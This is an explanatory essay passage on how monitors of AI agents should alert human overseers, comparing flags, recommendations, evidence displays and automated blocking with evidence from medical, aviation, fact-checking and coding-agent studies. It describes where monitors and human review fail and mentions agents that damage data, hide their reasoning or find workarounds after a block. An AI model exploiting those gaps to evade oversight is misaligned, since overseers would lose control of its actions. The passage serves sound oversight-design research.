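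F. Perry Wilson, a kidney specialist at Yale, and colleagues ran four randomised trials of increasingly specific alerts for acute kidney injury. The first, from 2015, only alerted clinicians to the injury, according to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists. The second used a pop-up that linked to the same menu of tests for every patient (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*). The third prompted clinicians to stop particular drugs (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*). In the fourth, a physician and a pharmacist wrote recommendations for each patient within an hour of the alert (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024, *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*).

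| Year | Message | Patients | Care with the message, compared with usual care | Patients who got worse, compared with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Kidney injury is present | 2,393 | No difference in specialist consultations or in drugs that can harm the kidneys | No difference |
| 2021 | Kidney injury is present, with a menu of tests | 6,030 | Fluids by drip: 38.4% and 34.8%. Urine test: 17.0% and 14.9% | 21.3% and 20.9% |
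| 2023 | Kidney injury is present, and these drugs may be worth stopping | 5,060 | At least one such drug stopped within a day: 61.1% and 55.9% | 23.1% and 25.3% |
| 2024 | Personal recommendations from a physician and a pharmacist | 4,003 | Recommendations carried out within a day: 33.8% and 24.3% | 19.8% and 18.4% |

*In the last three trials, "got worse" means that the injury became more severe or the patient needed dialysis or died, within 14 days. No difference in the last column is statistically significant.*

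The 2015 result fits the argument for recommendations well. *Electronic alerts may do more harm than good for kidney patients* (Medical Xpress, 2015) quotes Wilson as saying the team gave clinicians the tool and "didn't teach them how to use it". Some patients in the alert group had more specialist consultations and more dialysis, but this extra treatment was not associated with better care.

The 2021 trial had a more worrying result at the two of its six hospitals that did not train doctors. There, 15.6% of patients with alerts died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of patients without them. Wilson and colleagues tested several possible explanations, including extra fluids, the type of clinician who saw the alert and the number of other alerts, but none accounted for the deaths. The result may be due to chance. Although the p-value was 0.003, the researchers divided the hospitals into teaching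 and non-teaching only after seeing that results varied, which makes the p-value weaker evidence. However, the death rate for such patients at these two hospitals had also been 8.6% two years earlier, so the comparison group's rate was not unusually low.

The team suggested, among other things, that an alert may push clinicians to act even when the patient doesn't need it, perhaps because they fear legal trouble if they do nothing. If that is right, leaving out the recommendation makes people improvise rather than leaving them free to think. A monitor that is going to prompt some response might as well recommend a sensible one.

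The 2023 trial shows that recommending an action can make people take it, but the effect was larger where experts disagreed about the right action. Guidelines strongly advise stopping anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, and clinicians stopped them for 79% of patients without an alert and 82% with one, so the alert added little. Experts disagree about whether to stop a group of blood-pressure drugs that also act on the kidneys. For those drugs, the alert raised the share from 62% to 71%, but patients were no better off.

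Alerts did seem to help patients who took acid-reducing drugs, of whom 27% got worse with alerts and 31% without. But Wilson and colleagues estimated that only about a tenth of that benefit came from stopping the drug. The alert may have led clinicians to pay closer attention to these patients, who were sicker than the rest, or the difference in this subgroup may be due to chance.

In the 2024 trial, the physician and pharmacist wrote their recommendations before anyone knew which patients were in the intervention group, and the researchers then withheld the notes for half of the patients. Clinicians carried out almost a quarter of the withheld recommendations anyway. Sending the notes raised the share by 9.5 percentage points, which still left about two-thirds of the advice undone. Before the trial, Wilson had suspected that clinicians did not know which tests and treatments to start with,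 as ConsultantLive's *KAT-AKI* reports. Telling them changed some of what they did but did not improve patients' outcomes.

These trials do not prove that specific messages change behaviour more than general ones. Each trial measured different actions, and the 2023 trial ran during the Covid pandemic, when patients were sicker. The bare alert of 2021 also raised the share of patients whose records mentioned the injury by seven percentage points, a bigger change than the 2023 alert achieved for drugs. But the comparisons with usual care in the last two trials are sound, and they show that recommendations led to more of the recommended actions.

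### Why more action did not mean healthier patients

Other studies have had similar results. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined an alert with a standard package of care for 2,208 patients in a Chinese hospital. This changed their treatment but not their outcomes. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found that patients whose clinicians received alerts were less likely to have their injury progress but no less likely to die.

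In July 2026, *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* described a study of earlier intervention, in which a machine-learning score identified patients at high risk before their creatinine had risen. Half of the 180 patients then saw a kidney specialist in person, who advised the medical team, while the other half saw one only if their team asked. Pharmacy Times' *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) reports that 42% of the first group and 36% of the second developed kidney injury, which is not a significant difference.

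Teams that had asked for a specialist fully followed 68% of the advice on drugs and fluids, compared with 41% for teams that were sent one without asking. The researchers suggest that advice seems less urgent before anything has gone wrong. Another reason may be that people who ask for advice already believe they have a problem. A monitor, like the specialists who were sent, usually gives advice without being asked.

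A recommendation helps only if it changes what people do and the change is worth making. If a share *a* of people would take the action unprompted, a share *b* would take it when it is recommended, and the action brings an average benefit *v*, then each recommendation is worth (*b* − *a*) × *v*. In the 2024 trial, *b* − *a* was 9.5 percentage points. Patients had an average of 3.6 recommendations each, so the recommendations led to about one extra action for every three patients.

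Given the trial's confidence interval, the advice may have cut the share of patients who got worse by as much as 1.1 percentage points. Each extra action could therefore have lowered a patient's risk by about three points without the trial detecting it. The result rules out a large benefit from advice that people mostly ignore, but it provides little evidence about what would happen if they followed it.

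Medicine also has few good treatments for acute kidney injury, so the trials' results depended on those treatments as well as on the message. When a monitor recommends refusing a deletion, following the recommendation will certainly keep the table, so *v* is large whenever the warning is right. The kidney trials probably understate the value of recommendations in cases like this. They may be a fairer guide when the concern is that an agent is hiding its reasoning, since it is much less clear what the engineer should do about that.

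### Advice when time is short

Doctors who treat serious injuries have to decide within minutes, so they have little time to turn a description into a plan. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* tested what helps them. The researchers recruited 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other clinicians from six US health systems, and analysed the answers of 34. Each participant heard 12 accounts of injured children, based on real cases in which the decision had been difficult, and decided whether to give each child a blood transfusion and whether to call for brain surgery. This gave 816 decisions in all. Each account lasted about a minute and a half, and participants then had another 30 seconds to finish answering.

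Participants worked through three of the cases without help. In three others, a display listed the child's vital signs and injuries as the speaker reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation for each treatment at the end of the account. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of these recommendations wrong and told participants only that the system could make mistakes.

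| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, compared with no help | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone, compared with no help | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, compared with information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the first of these differences is statistically significant. It shows that the full display helped, and participants took no longer to decide with it. But only the last row bears on whether to add a recommendation. The best estimate favours doing so, but the interval includes 1, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

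The results are also harder to interpret because participants often decided while the speaker was still talking. In a third of the decisions that should have come with a recommendation, they had moved on to the next case before it was shown. The next table shows the share of correct answers by when participants decided.

| | Settled during the account | Settled after the account |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 56% | 55% |
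| Information alone | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The two displays were identical until the account ended, yet most of the fuller display's advantage is in answers that participants settled on before any recommendation appeared. Part of this gap may arise because the left-hand column excludes people who later corrected a mistake, which raises its accuracy. People may also have listened more carefully when they expected the system to check their answer. Either way, most of the right answers did not come from the recommendation. Participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation only 15 times, and switched to a wrong answer after an incorrect recommendation twice.

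The advice usually came after a first answer, so it worked mainly as a check. One emergency physician said that disagreement with the system was useful even when the system was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". This would explain why the researchers detected no difference in accuracy between correct and incorrect recommendations. A simple prompt to reconsider might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test this. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations, and some worried about legal consequences if they went against one.

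An engineer who has four seconds to review a command will rarely have formed an opinion before the monitor's message arrives. The paper describes three earlier experiments, all with non-experts, that suggest how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI prediction at the start of a task, and those with less time were less likely to depart from it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues gave the AI's advice after people had made a first decision, and those with less time tended to keep their own answer. Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure answered faster if they saw the recommendation first rather than later, with similar accuracy.

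People in a hurry seem to stick with the first answer they get. Putting the recommendation first saves time, but a wrong one then does more harm, as wrong commands did for the pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment. Recommending first suits a monitor that is very reliable or whose mistakes have minor consequences.

### Collision warnings between aircraft

Airliners carry a monitor that meets both of these conditions fairly well. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates how soon their paths could cross. Between about 20 and 48 seconds before the closest approach, it issues a traffic advisory, which works like a flag. It announces "Traffic, traffic" and shows where the other aircraft is. Pilots use this to look for the aircraft and prepare, but they are trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. If the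 danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory about 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. This names the manoeuvre, such as "Climb, climb", and the pilot should begin it within about five seconds.

The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS recommends a manoeuvre partly because pilots have little time, and partly because neither pilot can choose safely alone. If both see the danger and decide to descend, they may still collide. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate over a radio link so that one tells its pilot to climb and the other tells its pilot to descend. A pilot who knew only where the other aircraft was would not know the most important fact, which is what the other pilot is about to do. An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet also usually does little harm, so some false alarms are acceptable.

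Pilots still do not always comply with TCAS. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 that, in one set of radar records, only about 13% of pilots responded as quickly and firmly as its designers had assumed. Most of the others moved in the right direction, but too slowly or too gently. Roughly a quarter of all the pilots moved the opposite way, some of them probably because they had seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe.

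On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both crews received a traffic advisory from their collision avoidance system, TCAS. Seven seconds later, a Swiss air traffic controller, who was working alone and had noticed the conflict late, told the Russian crew to descend. They had just begun descending when their TCAS told them to climb. The cargo plane's TCAS told its pilots to descend, and they obeyed. The controller, who could not see either TCAS instruction, repeated his order to descend, and the Russian crew followed it. The planes collided at just under 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

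TCAS was right in this case, and the accident is often cited as proof that pilots should obey the machine. But the Russian crew had only a few seconds to choose between two contradictory recommendations, and neither "climb" nor "descend" came with a reason that would have helped them. German investigators found that the rules on which instruction took priority were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Russian crew's choice was fatal partly because the cargo crew obeyed TCAS. If the cargo plane had stayed level, the Russian jet would probably have passed about a thousand feet beneath it.

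International rules now explicitly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when a controller says otherwise. Later versions of TCAS are also better at reversing an instruction when the other aircraft isn't following its own. An engineer could face a similar conflict if the monitor recommends restoring last night's backup while the agent that damaged the table proposes to repair it. Two engineers could also receive separate recommendations about the same database that are safe only if both engineers follow them. A company that wants its overseers to act on recommendations within seconds has to decide in advance whose recommendation prevails, and its monitors have to keep checking whether people have carried out earlier ones.

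## The case for showing evidence and holding back the verdict

Flags and recommendations both give the overseer a conclusion. People who favour evidence displays think that this replaces the overseer's own judgement, and that a monitor should supply evidence to judge from instead. In the earlier example of an old invoicing job that nobody had switched off, a display showing that `invoice_job_old` was reading `orders_archive` would give the engineer a better chance of spotting the false alarm than a bare flag would.

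When overseers adopt the monitor's verdict, the company also loses a second opinion. Suppose the monitor and the engineer, judging separately, would each be right about 80% of commands and make their mistakes independently. If someone looks again whenever the two disagree, a mistake gets through only when both are wrong, which happens on 4% of commands (0.2 × 0.2).

Now suppose the engineer reads the monitor's verdict first and adopts its mistake in three-quarters of the cases where they would otherwise have corrected it. Those cases make up 16% of commands (0.8 × 0.2), so the engineer now lets through mistakes on 12% of commands that they would have caught. Adding the 4% that both would have got wrong independently, mistakes get through on 16% of commands, although the engineer is as capable as before. The real loss would be smaller, because a monitor and an engineer who read the same logs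 will often make the same mistakes.

### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) calls this approach "evaluative AI" and introduces it with two imaginary friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster tells you what to do and then gives reasons, as most decision software does. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

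Miller's criticism also applies to software that explains its recommendations. An explanation of why the software chose A gives reasons for A and against B, so it does little to help someone who suspects B is right. In several experiments Miller reviews, people paid little attention to explanations, and in some cases explanations increased over-reliance.

An evaluative tool would instead give evidence for and against whichever option the person wants to examine. Miller's example is a tool that narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three, from which the doctor chooses one to examine. If the doctor chooses basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the points in favour, such as scarring and occasional bleeding, and the points against, such as itching and an asymmetric shape. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma before deciding. The tool still selects the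 three diagnoses by itself, and a doctor may never consider one that it has left out.

The design follows research on how experts decide. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about all of them did little better. The most successful trainees jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A monitor could help an engineer do the same. If the engineer first thinks `orders_archive` is safe to delete, the monitor could report that nobody has opened the table by hand for 14 months, but that a program reads it every night.

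Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built and tested a tool of this kind using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, the weight is

log (probability of *e* if *h* is true / probability of *e* if *h* is false).

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose 90% of tables in use have been read in the past day, compared with 10% of abandoned tables. A recent read is then nine times as likely if the table is in use, which gives a weight of about +2.2 using natural logarithms. If missing documentation is a third as likely for a table in use as for an abandoned one, its weight is about −1.1. The weights of independent pieces of evidence add up, so these two total +1.1, which triples the odds that the table is in use. An engineer who knows what share of tables are in use could then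 work out the probability, so a display with exact weights comes close to stating a verdict.

In Le and colleagues' experiments, people who saw evidence on both sides decided more accurately than people who saw a recommendation or only the AI's explanation, and they relied on the AI less. When the AI was right, they also ignored it slightly more often than people given recommendations did.

Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation. He proposes evaluative AI for rare, high-stakes decisions where the person has time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. People who oversee agents make both kinds of decision. An engineer may approve hundreds of routine commands in a day and then face one that could destroy the company's records.

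### Deciding before seeing the advice

Showing the verdict late is another way to protect the overseer's judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with "cognitive forcing", which interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think. Checklists and compulsory pauses are older examples from medicine.

The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, and for each one they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong about the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made a decision before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to get it. Results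 did not differ significantly among the three designs.

| | Right ingredient, all questions | When the AI was wrong | When the AI was right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | about 40% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | about 72% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | about 67% |

*The last column follows from the other two, given that the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions.*

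Wrong advice greatly reduced people's accuracy when they saw it immediately, and forcing recovered a little under half of the loss. But forcing made no difference to overall accuracy. It seems to have raised accuracy by about 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Forcing would be more useful if the AI's mistakes did more harm than its correct advice did good.

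People also liked the more protective designs less and rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more a person liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. This casts doubt on Miller's show of hands, because people may prefer Prudence in the abstract but still choose Bluster when they are busy.

Forcing also helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, it raised from 2% to 11% the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right despite wrong advice. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which is not a statistically significant change.

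Miller argues that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. After the delay, the person still gets the same one-sided case for the same answer. The delay alone also gives them no new information, so an engineer who has to choose "run" or "refuse" before seeing the monitor's opinion can only guess unless the screen also shows some facts about the table.

### Checking facts with and without a verdict

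Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated the evidence from the verdict more thoroughly in their experiments for *Human-AI Complementarity*. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's AI model, had given to users. Specially trained raters had already established whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers then built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict to measure the fact-checker's confidence.

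The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while people working alone judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote among people. When the researchers used the people's votes for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%. This figure may be slightly too high, because they chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

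They then tested what help people should get with the 280 hard sentences. Ten separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of the fact-checker's output or none of it. The table gives the average individual accuracy in five of the groups.

| What people saw | All hard sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
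| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated) |
| Opposing cases for "accurate" and "inaccurate" | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Quotes and search results raised accuracy by about six points from an unaided 67.3%, and were the only form of help that significantly improved on no help. One chart in the paper gives the unaided figure as 69.3%, but 67.3% appears in the detailed results and fits the figures for right and wrong verdicts. Reasoning with a verdict helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong.

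People who saw only a verdict did better than unaided people when it was right, and not significantly worse when it was wrong. When the researchers added reasoning or a confidence score, people did significantly worse with a wrong verdict than without help. People may find a verdict harder to discount when it comes with an argument or a percentage.

There is strong evidence that a supported verdict misleads people (p < 0.001), but weaker evidence that quotes are the best form of help. People did better with quotes than with no help (p = 0.023), but this was one of nine such comparisons, so chance could more easily have produced the result. Quotes did significantly better than either opposing cases or a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the other displays.

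The quotes may have done no harm when the verdict was wrong because the fact-checker often found the right web pages but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Software also checked that every quote was genuine. An overseer would not have this protection if the monitor looked in the wrong place. If the monitor searched only the past month's log for the quarterly refund records, its evidence display would show "No reads found in the past month", which is true but would encourage the engineer to delete the records.

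The best form of help also depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with quotes alone, the full output raised people's accuracy by about 7 points when the verdict was right and lowered it by about 19 when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way on other sentences, the full output would be better whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would score about 82% with the full output and 78% with quotes. But the AI alone would score 90%, so there would be little reason to have a person check its facts. A person adds most where the AI is unsure, which is also where its verdict is least reliable.

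### What practice changed

The researchers ran another round to collect more votes from people who saw quotes. With those votes on the hard sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest, the combined system reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the combination with unaided people. However, the unaided votes came from the first round, while some of the people who saw quotes had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the two-point gain.

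A later round supports that suspicion. By then, unaided people were right about 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. They scored 74.1% on the hard sentences, and quotes no longer made a significant difference. Practised people combined with the AI reached 90.3% when they worked unaided and 90.5% when they saw quotes. Showing the full output with a confidence score was now harmful overall, and lowered accuracy on the hard sentences to 70.0%.

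Engineers who review agents every day are more like the practised raters than the beginners. For them, these results support leaving out the verdict more strongly than adding the evidence. But fact-checkers can search the web themselves, whereas an engineer may have no other quick way to find out when a program last read a table. Showing evidence could still help experienced overseers if it gives them facts they can't easily get elsewhere.

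Paying people for accuracy did not stop wrong AI verdicts from misleading them. The researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong.

Every form of help also made people slower, and search results and quotes added more time than most of the others. A busy engineer could read the three-line database display, but not several pages of search results.

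### Evidence that arrives after the verdict

A designer might hope to get the benefits of both approaches by giving a verdict and inviting the overseer to check it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this as a simple form of scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

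In their larger study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 difficult questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, two areas of law and Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, knowing that it was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a new estimate.

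Participants grew more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they confirmed any claim in its argument. An engineer who reads "Refuse this command" could do the same, by searching the access log for a recent read and stopping when they find one.

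Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help, as those who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might have helped.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time. The two best scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign these ten people at random, and the group is too small to show that hiding the answer helps. But people who started their 20 minutes of research with GPT-4's argument had no visible advantage over those who researched for the same time without it.

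Recchia and colleagues also warn that overseers may be biased by an answer they have only guessed. Evidence displays can invite such guesses. If a monitor shows the access log only when it detects a possible problem, the engineer will soon learn that a log means "refuse", and the display will work as a flag even though it contains no verdict. A company could avoid this by showing the same facts for every deletion, or for a random sample of harmless deletions as well as the suspicious ones.

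### Showing more than one answer

If a single verdict makes people one-sided, a monitor could present arguments for several verdicts. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of scalable oversight, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges. Debate works only if the true answer is easier to defend than the false one.

The opposing cases in the Google DeepMind study were a one-round debate of this kind, with no replies. They did not mislead people when the AI was wrong, but they also did not help when it was right. The researchers point out that the cases gave people twice as much to read as the next longest form of help, and that the model had no training in arguing both sides. Many participants may have ignored the text.

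In a smaller study by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four questions after talking to GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half and 75% for the AI alone. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They did help people when the AI was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

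In 72 of the conversations, the participant was right even though the AI had given the wrong answer when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 of these, the participant got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In 20 others, the AI changed its answer and supported the right one. Neither way of reaching the right answer would work well with an AI that was consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

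Some earlier experiments found that people judged better after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser. But the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made it easier to beat than an AI that gives its honest opinion and is usually right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method had helped human judges more than a leading model's honest opinion did.

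In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people saw two candidate answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a short explanation of each. This is a compromise between a single verdict and a debate. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deception. On 122 questions where the model was least confident, people were right 28.4% of the time unaided and 38.3% with the two answers, while the model alone scored 37.7%.

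People improved by about 17 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points, not a significant gain, on those it got wrong. Since the model was right on 37.7% of the questions, about two-thirds of the overall gain came from people adopting its correct answers. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Showing two answers in a fixed order can therefore work much like giving one recommendation, so designers who want people to compare the answers should at least vary which comes first.

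The study also shows where the Google DeepMind approach may fail. That approach sends a case to a person when the AI is unsure, so it works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On the three sets of questions about deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Over 952 test questions of all kinds, combining people's answers with the model's raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The participants were not experts, and the model was far from the strongest available, so other combinations might do better.

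In one set of conversations, people were better at spotting attempts to manipulate someone, while the model was better at spotting technical threats. But people can use such strengths only if the help they get directs them to the right question. When the model divided the deception tasks into smaller questions for people to answer, the questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and never about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. A monitor that chooses which facts to display could make the same mistake, giving the engineer accurate details about a table's size and age when the concern is the agent's reason for deleting it.

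### Software that comments on a person's work

Critiquing software provides an assessment only after the user has started working on a solution. A 2003 introduction from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, defines a critiquing system as a program that takes a problem and the user's partial or finished solution, and returns a critique of that solution. The program can point out a contradiction or a skipped step without being able to solve the whole problem. The introduction recommends such systems where people are unwilling to give up the decision.

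The best-known example comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist may need to identify the antibodies in the patient's blood, since some can attack donated red cells. This takes a series of tests and inferences, and an early mistake can cause errors in the later steps.

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020), a 1990s study that its journal has reissued online, tested 32 certified technologists using software that either completed parts of the analysis on request or monitored their analysis and criticised it as they went. The technologists made 29% more errors with the version that completed parts of the analysis. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared the critiquing design with no computer help. Technologists who used the critic misdiagnosed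 significantly fewer cases (p < 0.000005).

The comparison of the two designs was only a pilot, but it bears on whether a monitor's opinion has to replace a person's. The critic did tell technologists when it thought they were wrong, so the benefit cannot have come from withholding every verdict. It probably came from the technologists reasoning through the problem first, which gave them something to compare with the criticism. Those who asked the software to complete a step received a result they had not worked out themselves.

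Criticism can also come too late. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics* describes research on software for designers, in which some critics commented as soon as they detected a problem and others waited until the designer asked. Designers often consulted the second kind only when they thought they had finished, and by then the problem took too much work to fix.

Monitoring an agent differs from both cases because the agent has done the work and the engineer starts with no reasoning of their own. To use a critic, the engineer would first have to make a provisional choice. The screen could show the three lines of evidence about `orders_archive`, let the engineer choose "run" or "refuse", and display the monitor's opinion only if it disagreed. The command would not run until this check was finished, so a mistaken first choice would do no damage. This would take far more of the engineer's time than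 reading verdicts, so a company could reserve it for commands that can't be undone. The engineer might also start choosing "run" without reading the evidence, expecting the monitor to object to anything dangerous.

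## The case for letting the monitor act and asking people less often

Flags, recommendations and evidence displays work only if the engineer reads the message before answering it. An engineer who clicks "run" on nearly every command will delete `orders_archive` whether the screen shows a warning that the data is in use, a recommendation to refuse, or the access log. People who favour automated blocking conclude that the form of the message hardly matters, and that the monitor should stop dangerous commands itself.

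The best evidence for this approach comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews these commands instead. The classifier allows or blocks each one, and after a block the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans.

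### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because careful users would also approve 97% if three in every 100 commands were bad and they refused only those. But many users were clearly trying to get rid of the prompts. Almost half of command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, an automated block adds a check where there was none.

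Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual commands. Part of this gap arises because users normally revise a plan by rejecting it. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a user who picks "No, keep planning" then tells Claude what to change, so many rejections may have nothing to do with danger. Still, the gap suggests that people engage more when they are asked once per task about something they have an opinion on.

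OpenAI made a similar change to its own coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage it can do, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside the company. The old system would have interrupted the user for 720 of them. The reviewing model approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Someone who gets three questions instead of 720 has time to read them, although OpenAI's figures don't show whether people answer them more carefully.

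### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic tested how well people notice danger in these prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. The next table compares the testers' answers with the classifier's decisions on the same commands.

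| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

*The figures 137 and 110 follow from the others.*

Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers and the classifier had erred independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. The testers therefore provided very little of the second opinion that evidence displays are meant to protect.

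Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. The drop is probably due to fatigue, but unless Anthropic chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random, the testers who had reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

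The testers worked in an environment that Anthropic had set up for the study, on code that was not their own. They had nothing to lose and little sense of what was normal there. An engineer who knows that the invoicing program reads `orders_archive` has a reason to stop that a hired tester lacks. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also benefits if users accept fewer interruptions, because it sells the agent. It reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour. But Willison points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's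 safety results, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

The experiment did not test flags, which is its most important limit for choosing between flagging and blocking. Its prompts asked for permission without describing a danger, so it compared the classifier with people who had no help from it. Anthropic could have shown some testers the same command with the classifier's warning above it. If most of them had then refused, a flag would have given nearly the same protection as blocking and left the decision with a person.

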